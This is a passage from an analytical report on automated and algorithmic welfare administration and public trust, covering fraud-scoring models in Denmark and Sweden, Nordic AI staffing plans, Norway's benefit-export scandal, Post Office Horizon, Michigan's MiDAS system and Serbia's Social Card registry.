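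People UDK flags may also be unable to object to the model, because Danish administrative law does not require an authority to tell them that an algorithm started the case. A mother asked about her household might think a neighbour reported her.

Two earlier Danish systems ended after public criticism. In 2018 the municipality of Gladsaxe piloted a model that combined more than 200 indicators to predict which children were at risk. The pilot caused a backlash over privacy and ended in 2019. The employment authorities had a model that predicted long-term unemployment partly from a person's "origin", and they dropped it after a journalist and Copenhagen academics found it discriminatory. Publicity can evidently correct a Danish system, but in both cases people outside the agency knew enough about the model to criticise it.

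### Sweden's sick-child benefit

The Swedish social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, has used machine learning since 2013 to choose which sick-child benefit applications to investigate. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet analysed people the model had selected and reported in November 2024 that it had disproportionately flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds, low earners and people without a university degree.

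Ordinary caseworkers handled some of the checks and allowed for honest mistakes, but the highest-scoring cases went to investigators who suspected deliberate fraud from the start and had wider powers to collect information about the parent. An error in the model could therefore affect how officials treated a parent before they had read her file.

The agency replied that the system complied with Swedish law and that people entitled to the benefit would receive it whether or not the model had flagged them. Amnesty called on the agency to stop using the model. The agency's point about entitlement is relevant, because a parent who is eventually paid has lost less than one who receives a false debt. But flagged parents still face delays and are treated as suspects, and the checks can deter them from applying again.

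A group that is flagged more often is not necessarily treated unfairly, since it might make more false claims. The randomised Swedish study from 2006 offers some evidence against that explanation for women, because it found less excess use of this benefit among women than among men. If that was still true when the model was in use, selecting disproportionately many women would be hard to defend, although excess use includes honest error as well as false claims.

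Sweden checks some claims at random, so it is better placed than Denmark to find out whether its model flags honest women more often than honest men. A random sample shows how often each group makes wrong claims, regardless of whom the model flags. Without one, an agency mainly collects data on people it already suspects.

### When software takes the easy cases

Three less dramatic cases show how automation changes the work staff still do. *AI, automation, and public authority* (2026), a study by the think tank Demos Helsinki for the Foundation for European Progressive Studies (FEPS), reviewed 11 Nordic authorities, then examined three of them through interviews and documents. Trade unions, which have an interest in whether automation replaces staff, are partners in the wider programme. The study concludes that the main difficulties are rarely technological and more often involve skills,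 legal interpretation, purchasing, accountability and public trust.

The Finnish Immigration Service has gradually automated decisions since 2016 and now uses automation for eight types of residence permit. Routine decisions have become more efficient, but staff spend more of their time on complicated cases, quality control and testing the software. Residence permits are not benefits, but deciding on either involves similar work in applying rules to an application.

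In Norway, the welfare agency Nav has automated decisions on sickness benefit since 2018. Finér (2026), in *Raportti*, reports that one caseworker could once handle more than 100 cases a day but now handles fewer than ten, because the easy cases are now decided automatically.

That does not mean Norwegian caseworkers have become less productive. Suppose that out of every 100 claims, 95 take two minutes each and five take 50 minutes each. All 100 take 440 minutes, or about one seven-and-a-half-hour working day. Once software decides the easy claims, a caseworker can finish only nine hard ones a day. That is about 90% fewer claims than before, but the office needs 43% less caseworker time for the same 100 claims. Testing and quality control use up some of the time saved. We therefore can't tell from the Nav figure whether automation saved money overall.

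Automating ordinary claims affects how errors are caught. A caseworker who reads 100 ordinary claims a day may notice that something odd keeps happening to workers with two employers. If she sees only nine difficult claims, she can't see that pattern, and the people who test the software have to find the problem. An agency is probably using its staff well if it moves them from deciding cases to quality control, but if it cuts them, it is relying on claimants to report its mistakes.

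The Swedish employment service, Arbetsförmedlingen, has used machine learning since 2020 to help decide which jobseekers need more personal support. An official formally makes the decision, and has to give separate reasons only if she departs from the system's recommendation. That gives a busy official a reason to agree even when she has doubts, so the human review may be weaker than it looks.

Johannes Mikkonen, one of the study's researchers, also warns that if the software narrows what officials can decide but leaves them responsible for the decision, they may answer for mistakes they had little power to prevent. For jobseekers, the most serious error is probably when the model wrongly classifies them as able to find work alone. They get less help but no letter to appeal against, so they never see the error.

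### Thirty thousand posts

The Danish government that took office in 2026 promises in its founding programme to make a "massive" investment in AI and free at least 30,000 full-time public-sector posts by 2035, according to *30.000 årsværk* (Sanganee, 2026), a critical article in a left-wing newspaper.

Børsen's *Regeringens AI-mål for den offentlige sektor er fornuftigt og fremsynet* (2026) gives both sides of the economic argument. Carl-Johan Dalgaard, a former head of Denmark's economic council, objects that the state can use the hours AI saves to employ fewer people or to provide better services, but cannot use the same hours for both. Anders Borup Christensen, chief economist of the Danish employers' confederation, defends the government's target. He wants the freed workers to move to private firms, and points to the steep rise in administrative staff in central government.

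Denmark's target of 30,000 full-time posts is less extravagant than it sounds, since it is about 4% of the roughly 750,000 in the public sector, spread over nine years. Finland's finance ministry expects far more. Its top official, Juha Majanen, has described a public sector that runs on AI by 2031, with productivity at least 20% higher, according to Demokraatti's *Tutkija kansliapäällikön tekoäly-hallintohaaveista* (2026). Teemu Roos, a professor of computer science in Helsinki, doubts the calculation because studies have typically found gains of only a few per cent. Most of those studies cover private firms, but Roos sees no reason why the public sector should differ much. Older studies may understate what AI can do now, because it has improved quickly, but agencies will still need time to change their systems and train their staff.

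A gain of a few per cent would be close to the Danish target if all the time saved could be turned into posts. That is difficult when the savings are ten minutes here and there, from people who are still needed for the rest of the day. Mikkonen argues in *Tekoäly ei ole oikotie säästöihin* (Demokraatti, 2026) that new technology seldom raises productivity quickly and brings extra work and investment. He also warns that agencies without the expertise to buy and supervise complex systems will become dependent on their suppliers.

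An agency that shows the software works before it reduces its staff can keep enough people to check the results. The Danish budget may reverse that order. Under the agreement for next year's budget, ministries must find another 800 million kroner in savings from 2028 to 2030, while a new fund speeds up the adoption of AI. Computerworld's *Finansministeren efter AI-kritik* (2026) reports that the trade union DM fears the government is counting the gains before anyone has achieved them. The finance minister, Peter Hummelgaard, answered that administration must shrink and that the state will use AI responsibly. His ministry has given no figure for the expected gains from AI and says each ministry will decide how to make its savings.

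Denmark relies on AI far less than the level that lowered trust in the British survey experiment. But if agencies have to make the planned savings before the expected productivity gains appear, human review is one of the easier things to cut, since nobody outside the agency will notice at first.

### A chatbot for 60,000 civil servants

The state's own chatbot, StatGPT, is the largest single step so far. According to Computerworld's *Om få uger åbner Brian Arreborg Hansen for AI* (2026), 60,000 employees in 120 state institutions will have access to it from 1 January 2027. The agency responsible for it normally introduces software such as payroll systems, where everybody knows who will use it and for what, but neither is clear in advance with generative AI.

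That makes the risks hard to assess. A tool that summarises a medical file can do much more damage than one that rewrites an email. If each employee used StatGPT once a day and just one answer in 1,000 contained a mistake that its reader missed, there would be 60 such mistakes every working day, or about 13,000 a year. Most would be trivial, but the serious ones would be hard to find afterwards.

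Municipal social workers handle many of the most sensitive welfare cases. A planned law on AI in public administration could speed up its use there as well. Computerworld's *AI buldrer ind i den kommunale sagsbehandling* (2026) describes uses ranging from administrative help to recommending the next step in a case. Marie Pallesgaard Vithen, deputy head of the Danish social workers' union, sees opportunities in these uses but also warns about them. One issue is how much time, skill and professional judgement caseworkers need to use AI well. If the software is meant to save time, managers may be reluctant to give caseworkers extra time to use it.

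A social worker who reads the software's recommendation on the next step before she reads the case file may look mainly for facts that support it, so the recommendation can come close to being the decision. If she reads the whole file first, she can compare the recommendation with her own opinion.

### How often do caseworkers get it wrong?

None of this would count against AI if human caseworkers did worse, and there are good reasons to automate. Nordic populations are ageing, so there will be more people to care for and fewer to do the work. Caseworkers who no longer copy income figures between screens can spend that time on families in trouble. Software also applies a rule the same way in Aalborg and Copenhagen, and Denmark created UDK partly to make decisions more uniform. Too little data can also hurt people, as out-of-date income details did in Swedish benefit decisions.

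Looking for fraud without a model is not always gentler. Danish municipalities also act on anonymous tips and repeatedly reassess whether people are entitled to benefits, and Amnesty International criticises these methods too. A tip can come from a neighbour who dislikes foreigners, and nobody can audit the neighbour's judgement for bias as they could audit a model.

Danish claimants often challenge decisions. The national appeals board, Ankestyrelsen, received 69,076 complaints in 2025, according to B.T.'s *Statslige styrelser får fortsat flere klager* (2026). Complaints to the ombudsman and the patient complaints agency have also risen. Aske Halling, an assistant professor, thinks the rise is good, although it puts pressure on the authorities. People may be complaining more because agencies make more mistakes, or because they know their rights and expect an honest answer. If the second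 explanation is right, some of the money a trusting country spends on correcting decisions is well spent.

In recent years the board has changed or sent back roughly a third of the municipal decisions on social services that it has reviewed. People mostly appeal when they think they have been treated badly, so the decisions that reach the board are worse than average, and this share can't be taken as Danish caseworkers' error rate across all cases. The board also sends some cases back because the file lacks information, and the municipality may then reach the same result.

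Appeals alone can't establish the true error rate. Suppose municipalities make 100,000 decisions, people appeal 2,000 of them, and the board finds a third of those wrong. That is about 670 errors. The error rate is 0.7% if all the other decisions were right, but 33% if they were wrong as often as the appealed ones. To find out, an agency would have to take a random sample of decisions by caseworkers and by software, and ask experts to decide them again without knowing which were which.

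Even a fair comparison of error rates would leave out how the errors are distributed. Suppose caseworkers get 3% of 100,000 cases wrong and software gets 1% wrong. The software makes 1,000 errors instead of 3,000. But the caseworkers' errors are scattered, some in the claimant's favour, while the software's may all hit people with irregular wages, month after month. Once the agency knows about the fault, it can find and refund those 1,000 people more easily, but until then they have good reason to believe that the system is against them.

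The case for automating simple payments from good register data is strong, and the Nordic countries have better data than most. The case for fraud scoring is weaker because neither Danish agencies nor their critics have figures on how many honest people come under suspicion.

### Has any of this lowered trust?

There seems to be no evidence that a Nordic AI failure has measurably lowered national trust. In the OECD survey, 44% of Danes trusted the national government in both 2023 and 2025, before and after Amnesty's report on Denmark came out in November 2024. Norway's most serious recent welfare scandal, in which the state wrongly punished people who took benefits abroad, came from misreading European law, not from AI.

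An unchanged figure is weak evidence of no effect, because a national survey can easily miss a loss of trust among a small group, and other events could have offset a fall. More likely, though, people had little to react to. Nobody has shown that UDK's models sent false debts to thousands of families, and the Danish and Swedish stories were about some groups being suspected more than others, which most people never experience.

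People flagged by a model can lose trust in the agency without blaming AI, because nobody tells them that software selected them. Algorithmic transference depends on people knowing that an algorithm has failed. Secrecy in Denmark may therefore be protecting trust in government software without making that software more trustworthy. It also keeps researchers from doing the most useful study, which would survey the people UDK flagged in past years and compare them with similar recipients, because the agency has overwritten the list.

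There are some signs that people are uneasy with digital public services. Computerworld's *Offentlig digitalisering skulle gøre livet lettere* ("Public digitalisation was supposed to make life easier", 2026) reports a survey in which one Dane in three said it had done the opposite. That complaint is more about websites than AI, and people can find a website irritating and still trust the agency that runs it.

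A more worrying finding comes from Finland, where nearly one person in three has abandoned official business online for fear of giving wrong information or misusing the service. Demokraatti's *DVV* (2026) reports this figure from the agency for digital and population data. Neither lack of skill nor general distrust can fully explain it, since about nine in ten Finns have at least basic digital skills, and most trust the civil service and expect it to treat benefit applications fairly.

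These people may think the state is honest and still fear what it will do if they tick the wrong box. Many probably finish later, by phone or with a relative's help, so the figure doesn't measure how many lose money. But the agency can't tell a claimant who gives up halfway through a form from someone who never applied, and surveys of trust in government wouldn't pick up the loss either.

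## Does high trust let errors run longer?

High trust may let an agency's errors run longer, but the victims' weakness seems to explain the length of failures in Norway and Britain better. An agency discovers many of its mistakes because somebody complains or checks, and people may do both less often where they assume that the agency is right. A mistake would then harm more people before it ended, so high trust would do harm even before anyone lost it. Norway is the best test of this argument, although AI played no part there. Its welfare agency misread European law for years and wrongly reclaimed money from people on sickness benefits, and courts sent some of them to prison. Judges, lawyers and academics in one of the world's most trusting countries mostly failed to notice the error. But a British failure lasted about 16 years in a country with much less trust in government.

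### How trust could delay discovery

If the mother in Copenhagen pays the 20,000 kroner because she assumes the agency's records are better than hers, nobody will look at her case again. If she complains instead, the caseworker and the appeals board may also assume the agency's records are better.

A simple model separates these two effects. Let n be the number of people whom a faulty rule harms each year, a the share of them who complain, and b the chance that a complaint makes somebody check the rule itself, not just the complainant's case. Then, on average,

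years until discovery = 1 / (n × a × b).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule harms 500 people a year, 5% of them complain, and one complaint in 100 leads someone to check the rule. On average, someone finds the error after four years, when the rule has harmed 2,000 people. Now suppose that people in a more trusting country complain twice as often, because they expect an honest answer, but only one complaint in 500 leads someone to check the rule. Finding the error then takes ten years on average, and the rule harms 5,000 people.

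Public trust could therefore shorten a failure by encouraging complaints. The danger comes mainly from trust among the officials and judges who handle them.

### Norway's benefit-export scandal

Norwegian law required people to stay in Norway while they received sick pay, an allowance for caring for someone seriously ill, or work assessment allowance, which supports people whose health keeps them from working. The welfare agency, Nav, could permit trips abroad, but generally for no more than four weeks a year. However, Norway belongs to the European Economic Area (EEA), and EU rules on free movement and social security override the Norwegian requirement, so recipients could travel within the EEA without asking first. Nav still stopped or reclaimed the benefits of people who did so. *On the Edge*, by Eriksen and Ikdahl, explains that Nav treated people as rule-breakers for shopping in Sweden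 or visiting family in Germany without permission.

A translation error may have contributed. According to Nordic Labour Journal's *How Norway got EU benefit regulations wrong for seven years*, Nav's internal report suggested that the foreign ministry had translated "temporary stay" as "temporary place of residence". Officials then concluded that only people living abroad were entitled to receive the benefits there.

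Caseworkers made the decisions by following written instructions. They used technology mainly to find out where people were, since Nav could trace the IP addresses people had logged in from. Nav often reported people to the police for fraud if they had received more than about 60,000 kroner during unapproved trips.

The known number of victims grew as officials reviewed old cases:

| When | People or decisions affected | Criminal convictions affected |
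|---|---|---|
| Late 2019 | about 2,400 decisions | at least 48, including 36 prison sentences |
| Mid-2020 | over 4,000 people | 75 (Nav's estimate) or 89 (prosecutors' estimate) |
| Later Nav investigations | at least 7,510 people | at least 64 |

The first row comes from Eurofound's *Norway latest developments working life Q4 2019* and the last from Eriksen and Ikdahl. The middle row comes from the official inquiry's report, *Blindsonen* ("The blind spot", Norges offentlige utredninger, 2020). At that stage, Nav thought it had wrongly demanded repayment from about 1,100 people, an average of 92,000 kroner each. One demand exceeded a million kroner. Nav had also wrongly stopped, cut or refused benefits for about 3,000 people.

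These counts leave out anyone who believed the rule and stayed at home. A woman on sick pay who gave up visiting her mother in Poland because she trusted Nav's account of the law would have lost a legal right without receiving any decision that Nav could later correct.

The failure lasted either seven or 25 years, depending on which legal rule one counts from. The inquiry focused on an EU social security regulation that took effect in Norway in June 2012. In 2021, the Norwegian Supreme Court ruled that the requirement had also breached the rules on free movement since 1994, when Norway joined the EEA.

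### Why nobody stopped it

The inquiry described several institutions that each relied on another to get the law right. Caseworkers followed Nav's written instructions, which were meant to spare them from interpreting the law. The head office assumed that Nav's appeals unit or the National Insurance Court, the tribunal that reviews Nav's decisions, would correct any error in the instructions. But the tribunal did not directly consider the problem until 2017. Prosecutors and the ordinary courts largely relied on Nav. Even the Supreme Court upheld a prison sentence for staying in another EEA country without permission. One defence lawyer who did raise EEA law was told that the accused had to obey "Norwegian rules".

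Checks lose much of their value when each checker assumes another has done the work. Suppose five bodies each have a 30% chance of spotting an error. If they check independently, all five miss it only 17% of the time (0.7⁵). If the last four accept the first one's answer, they all miss it 70% of the time.

The inquiry put less weight on excessive trust between institutions, which this case seems to show, than on poor knowledge of EEA law, staff cuts at Nav's head office and a culture in which few people questioned established practice. Governments had also focused more on preventing fraud and limiting payments abroad than on recipients' rights. Even a distrustful official might have missed the error if they knew nothing about the EU regulation.

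Some officials did know there was a problem. Eriksen and Ikdahl, law professors in Oslo, argue that "blind spot" is therefore a misleading name. In 2010, the tribunal ruled that Nav could not refuse unemployment benefit because a claimant was staying in another EEA country. Nav's director asked the ministry whether the ruling affected other benefits, specifically mentioning work assessment allowance. The ministry seems to have considered only unemployment benefit. In another case, someone living in Norway lost sick pay during a stay in Spain and went to court. Nav reversed its decision after consulting the ministry and government lawyers, but the general practice continued.

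With such concessions, even a successful complaint was unlikely to lead to a check of the rule, so b was close to zero. The claimant got the money, but the faulty instructions stayed in use. The Australian government did something similar when it did not appeal tribunal rulings against Robodebt.

The Norwegian book *Hvem skal passe på rettsstaten?* ("Who should look after the rule of law?") makes a related criticism, that the inquiry described Nav in passive language, which can make choices look like inattention. That criticism gained force in 2026, after parliament voted in April to make the government hand over a 2014 report it had kept secret on how Norway applied the rules. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Fritt Ords Honnør til ofre for trygdeskandalen* quotes Hadia Tajik, a former deputy leader of the governing Labour Party, who read the report and concluded that officials could already have understood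 in 2014 that the practice was largely wrong. As of August 2026, the government was still withholding documents about what officials did with the report, according to *Nekter fortsatt å gi innsyn* (Yttredal, 2026).

The response was slow even after the tribunal identified the error. In June 2017 the tribunal began overturning Nav's decisions because Nav had not considered the EU regulation, but some tribunal members continued to overlook the issue, so the rulings were inconsistent. The EU's Court of Justice also decided a British case on similar rules that year. Norway had submitted comments in the case and therefore received the judgment (*Fundamental misinterpretation led to Norwegian legal scandal*, Nordic Labour Journal).

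Nav's head office took the matter to the ministry only in December 2018. In June 2019, it told staff to apply the law correctly in future cases. Nav's fraud investigators then pointed out that innocent people might have criminal convictions. Nav had reported 33 people to the police since August 2017. A court convicted the last defendant on 17 September 2019, six weeks before the minister made the error public. Blind trust in Nav cannot explain the last two years of the error, because Nav's own lawyers knew the tribunal disagreed with them.

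Officials also applied the rules inconsistently. PRIO's *A Social Security Scandal with Deep Roots* notes that many people received official approval to take the same benefits abroad during these years. Anyone who had compared a good sample of decisions might have questioned the inconsistency, but individual claimants saw only their own.

### Did Norwegians lose trust in Nav?

Eriksen and Ikdahl write that the scandal shook Norwegian society, yet surveys show no lasting fall in trust attributable to it. In Respons Analyse's national poll, *Tillitsbarometeret* (2021), trust in parliament rose from 67% in 2019 to 77% in 2020, and trust in the government from 50% to 69%. The pandemic began between the two surveys and probably hid any effect of the scandal. The poll did not ask about Nav.

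Surveys of Nav's own users are more informative. Nav (2022) surveyed about 20,000 users in May and June 2022 and found that 71% trusted the agency, and that trust had been back at its pre-pandemic level for two years. That level comes from the 2019 survey, which predates the scandal if it also took place in the spring. Pedersen, Holbæk-Hanssen and colleagues (2024) found in *Slik opplever brukerne Nav* that trust was 71% again in 2023 and rose to 74% in 2024.

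The pandemic affected users' ratings of Nav more than anything else in the seven years to 2022. Satisfaction fell sharply in 2020, which Nav's *Årsrapport 2020* (2021) attributes mainly to long waits for unemployment benefit after applications almost quadrupled. People seem to have judged Nav more by whether their own money arrived than by how it treated others. Trust fell less than satisfaction, perhaps because users understood why Nav was struggling.

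Later national figures are mixed. DFØ's *Tilfredshet med det offentlige og tillit* (2023), a report by the government's agency for public management, found that trust in public institutions fell between 2021 and 2022, after rising during the pandemic. By 2025, trust in parliament and the government had partly recovered, but trust in public administration had fallen, according to Konsek (2025). Given the timing, the scandal is unlikely to have been the main cause of either fall.

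As in the Netherlands and Australia, these surveys don't show what happened to the victims' trust. Rune Halseth, who went to prison and now leads the victims' association, says the state promised victims it would examine everything but was then secretive with them for years. The board that assesses compensation claims was deadlocked in August 2026. *Klagde til europeisk domstol, fikk nei* (Skipperø, 2026) reports that in November the European Court of Human Rights rejected complaints from three victims who had already lost compensation cases in Norway. Two of them had received prison sentences. People who expected the state to put things right have had good reason to feel betrayed again.

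### Dutch judges review their own rulings

In autumn 2021, Dutch administrative judges published two reviews of their part in the childcare benefits scandal. The highest court for benefit disputes, a division of the Council of State, concluded that it had upheld the all-or-nothing rule for too long. The district courts found that they had mostly followed the higher court when they could have pushed harder for a different reading.

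In October 2019, the Council of State abandoned its strict reading of the law without waiting for parliament to change the law. A court could presumably have done the same earlier, though judges had believed that the law left them little choice.

The judges deferred mostly to the law's apparent wording and to a senior court, and a judge can follow a precedent while thinking poorly of the tax authority. There is good reason to follow precedent, since parents in Rotterdam and Groningen should get the same answer. But once the senior court is wrong, judges can repeat its mistake in hundreds of separate hearings. The reviews are also limited because judges were explaining their own conduct, and a mistaken view of the law is easier to admit than indifference to the parents in front of them.

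### Post Office Horizon

In 1999, Britain's state-owned Post Office began introducing accounting software called Horizon, which did not use machine learning. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most branches, and the Post Office held them responsible for missing money. Bugs in Horizon could make a branch's accounts show a shortfall when no money was missing. The Post Office demanded that subpostmasters cover the shortfalls, and between 1999 and 2015 it prosecuted more than 700 people using evidence from Horizon. Including cases brought by other prosecutors, there were more than 900 convictions.

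English law made it hard for subpostmasters to defend themselves in these cases. Prosecutors who relied on computer records once had to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament abolished that requirement in 1999, and courts went back to presuming that a computer worked unless there was evidence that it didn't. The Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held the records that might have provided such evidence, while a subpostmaster usually had only the accounts in which she appeared to owe money.

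*Computer Weekly*, a trade magazine, reported subpostmasters' complaints in 2009, but prosecutions continued for about six more years. In a lawsuit by 555 subpostmasters, the High Court ruled in 2019 that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. That ruling led courts to start overturning the convictions soon afterwards, and parliament quashed most of the rest in 2024.

So a country can go on imprisoning innocent people for years even when trust in its government is below Nordic levels. However, trust in government may be the wrong measure here, because a jury can distrust ministers and still trust the local post office and its computer. The Post Office had a good reputation, and many customers believed its accusations against people they had known for years, much as neighbours in the Netherlands believed the tax authority.

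### How long did each failure last?

The table compares the four failures. Each row lists an early warning, not always the first, that should have prompted a serious review.

| Failure | Began | Early warning | Ended | Total length | Time from warning to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, benefits abroad | 1994 or 2012 | Internal report, 2014 | 2019 | 25 or 7 years | 5 years |
| Netherlands, childcare benefits | 2005 | Internal legal memo, 2017 | 2019 | 14 years | 2½ years |
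| Australia, Robodebt | 2015 | Internal legal advice, 2014 | 2019 | 4 years | 5 years |
| Britain, Horizon prosecutions | 1999 | Press report, 2009 | 2015 | 16 years | 6 years |

Failures did not consistently last longer in countries with more trust in government. Norway has the most trust, and its failure was the longest if counted from 1994, but shorter than the Dutch and British ones if counted from 2012. Australia has more trust than the Netherlands, but its failure was ten years shorter.

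Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, especially when all four are famous. An error that a tribunal catches after six months rarely becomes a national scandal, so if high-trust countries catch most errors early, the table leaves out their successes.

Trust in computers helps explain Horizon, and perhaps Robodebt, where people had to disprove debts that software had calculated. It cannot explain the Norwegian case, where the error was in written instructions, or much of the Dutch case, where judges were upholding a legal rule.

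The victims' weakness fits all four cases better than high trust does. Most benefit recipients could not afford a long lawsuit, and ministers or officials had encouraged the public to see some of them as cheats. The Norwegian inquiry noted that the state's opponents in these cases were neither strong nor organised. Subpostmasters were often respected business owners, but each ran a separate branch, and helpline staff told many of them that nobody else had the same problem. They won after joining together. Robodebt stopped after a publicly funded legal service took a client's case to court.

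The victims' weakness only partly explains why the errors lasted. In Norway, tribunal members spotted the error in 2017, when the victims were still unorganised. The victims' weakness would also have mattered less if judges and prosecutors had checked the agencies' claims themselves. Their deference probably prolonged all of the failures except perhaps Robodebt, where the Australian tribunal repeatedly ruled against the department. But this deference occurred in Britain as well as Norway, so it need not come from high public trust.

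### Should people trust less?

The political scientist Pippa Norris argues in *In Praise of Skepticism* (2022) that trust should match trustworthiness and is not valuable in itself. It is a mistake to reject institutions that deserve trust (cynicism) or to trust institutions that don't (credulity). Norris thinks the usual worry about falling trust overlooks the danger of credulity, and she recommends a sceptical trust that depends on evidence of how an institution behaves.

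The Norwegian case supports Norris's warning but shows how hard it is to follow. Nav paid most people correctly, so its general record gave recipients good reason to trust it. But an institution can be trustworthy at one task and not at another, and recipients could hardly have known that Nav was misreading an EU regulation when the Supreme Court hadn't noticed. It is more reasonable to expect scepticism from judges and prosecutors, who have legal training and access to the whole file.

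Trusting societies also tend to have freer media and stronger watchdogs, which is one reply to the worry about credulity. Norway has ranked first in Reporters Without Borders' index of press freedom for most of the past decade. If people trust the state partly because others are watching it, failures may be shorter where trust is high.

The Norwegian case supports this reply mainly for the period after the error became public. The government appointed the inquiry within eleven days of the minister's announcement. By July 2020, Nav had re-examined 14,409 repayment cases and changed its decision in 843 of them. In Britain, 15 years passed between the first press report on Horizon and the law that cleared most of the victims. But Norway's free press could not report the error earlier because journalists didn't suspect it, and the country's watchdogs did not obtain the 2014 report until 2026.

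A better test is possible because the same EU regulation applies in every EU and EEA country. Researchers could examine how long each country took to apply the regulation's rules on benefits abroad correctly, including countries where nobody went to prison and no scandal followed. If trust lets errors run longer, more trusting countries should have taken longer, even after allowing for how well their officials knew EU law.

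## Do the same failures cost less elsewhere?

Failures of automated welfare systems in Michigan and Serbia have cost the state far less than the childcare benefits scandal cost the Dutch state, partly because the victims bore more of the loss themselves. It is less clear whether such failures also do less harm to society, because that depends mostly on how people behave after they lose trust, which nobody has measured well.

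### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

Michigan offered unemployed people little even before it automated. Its top payment of $362 a week was the lowest in the Midwest, according to the Michigan League for Public Policy, which wants more generous benefits. In 2012 the state became the first in the country to cut the maximum duration of benefits from 26 weeks to 20. The Unemployment Insurance Agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and the state auditor thought it might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) says these financial problems led the agency to hire contractors to build the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS).

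MiDAS started in October 2013. It looked for claimants whose information differed from their employer's, then followed fixed decision trees. According to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a summary of a federal appeal, the system determined that claimants had committed fraud if they chose certain answers on a multiple-choice questionnaire or failed to return it. Many people never saw the agency's notices, which went to old addresses or to online accounts they had stopped using after finding work. In some cases the agency later discovered that wages an employer had reported for a whole quarter had not been earned in the weeks the person claimed benefit. Robodebt's false debts arose in much the same way.

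The penalties were the harshest in the country. People accused of fraud had to repay the money they had allegedly taken, plus a penalty of four times that amount and interest. Michigan Engineering's *Built by humans. Ruled by computers* (2019) describes a man whom MiDAS accused of receiving $4,300 too much. With the penalty and interest, his bill came to about $22,000.

Claimants had 30 days to appeal. After that, the agency could take money from their wages and tax refunds without going to court (Michigan Public, 2015). Appealing on time didn't always prevent this. Grant Bauserman protested in time against a bill for $19,910, but the agency still took his tax refund. More than three months later, it accepted that he had been entitled to all his benefits, and it returned the money.

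### How many of the accusations were wrong?

The best-known error rate is 93%, which comes from a partial review described in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Kohl, in *Automated Stategraft*, a case study by a law professor who had represented some of the victims, applies that rate to all of the more than 60,000 fraud findings. The state's full review gave lower figures, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). It covered findings that people had not appealed:

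| Who made the finding | Cases | Share reversed | Number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | about 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | about 9,900 |
| **All** | **62,784** | **70%** | **about 44,100** |

The agency says that in most of the reversed cases, people had been overpaid but had not intended to cheat. By this account, many of the people falsely accused of fraud did owe part of what MiDAS billed them. Someone overpaid $1,000 by mistake should have repaid $1,000, but MiDAS billed them for at least $5,000. The agency was judging its own work, however, and had an interest in describing the errors this way.

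The error rate was about half as high when an investigator was involved, but 44% is still very bad for a process that included a person. The comparison is also rough, because the agency did not randomly choose which cases to send to investigators.

### How Michigan stopped, and what it paid

There were early signs that something was wrong. The agency recorded more than 26,000 fraud cases in 2014, over five times the yearly average. A fund that received penalties and interest grew from about $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and state legislators took $10 million from it to help balance the budget. Some of that money came from people who had committed fraud, but the state had less reason to question accusations because it profited from them.

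The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* describes how the automated findings ended. A lawyer at the agency testified that he had recommended changes to the decision trees and that nobody acted on them. In August 2015 the director turned off the automatic fraud decisions after staff warned her that the system was finding fraud too often. The next month, the US Department of Labor told the agency that federal rules did not allow an automated system to make such decisions. According to Kohl, the software's supplier gave the newspapers more credit for ending the automated findings. The failure lasted just under two years, shorter than Robodebt and far shorter than the Dutch scandal.

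Compensation took much longer. In 2017 the state began refunding $20.8 million and dropped criminal charges against 186 people, according to AP's *Michigan reverses 70% of unemployment fraud cases* (2017). The Michigan Attorney General's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019) says the refunds went to nearly 40,000 people, about $520 each, though Michigan Public (2017) put the number of people at about 20,000. The refunds did not make up for bankruptcies or the loss of homes in the meantime. AP's *Michigan settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud cases* (2017) reports that a federal lawsuit brought new safeguards, but the plaintiffs had not asked for damages.

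Bauserman and others sought damages in a case that lasted almost nine years. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that victims had to file within six months of first losing money or property, which reduced the number who could be paid. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the same court held by four votes to three that people could claim damages from the state for violating their constitutional rights. A lower court approved a $20 million settlement in January 2024, and Bridge Michigan (2024) reports that about 3,200 people would share it. They make up about 8% of those wrongly accused and would receive an average of $6,250 each before any legal fees.

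Kohl reports that the agency was still taking wages at that point from victims who had missed the 30-day deadline, because it treated their cases as final. In 2025, a court was considering a $55 million settlement for more than 23,000 people who said the agency had wrongly asked them to repay pandemic benefits (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *New date set for final hearing in pandemic-era class action against UIA*, 2025).

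### Serbia's Social Card

Financial social assistance, Serbia's benefit for its poorest residents, pays about €100 a month. In March 2022 the country introduced the Social Card registry, which combines data from many official databases. If the data suggest that someone no longer qualifies, the registry sends a "red flag" and a social worker has to review the case urgently. Amnesty International's *Trapped by Automation* describes how this went wrong, based mainly on interviews with 21 people who had lost their assistance.

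One of them, Mirjana, lost her daughter in February 2023. A human rights organisation sent her about €170 towards the funeral, the registry treated it as income, and she lost her assistance the same month. She won her second appeal with free legal help, after months without support. Another family lost its assistance because two cars were still registered to the grandfather, who had sold them for scrap years earlier.

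Social workers could have caught such errors, and before the registry some of them knew not to trust the car records. But they often told recipients that "the new system from Belgrade" had decided and that they could do nothing. The registry also seems to work mainly against recipients. It quickly flags a person who earns more one month, but if the income stops the next month, it doesn't restore the benefit and the person has to apply again.

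The number of recipients fell quickly after the registry began, but it had already been falling. The figures come from A 11 Initiative, a Serbian human rights organisation that wants the law repealed. *Two years of the Social Card Law* gives the figures up to February 2022, and *Social Card continues to push poor people out* gives the two most recent.

| Date | Recipients |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 244,160 |
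| 2019 | 226,897 |
| February 2022 | 211,266 |
| August 2023 | about 176,000 |
| March 2025 | 152,982 |
| March 2026 | 150,226 |

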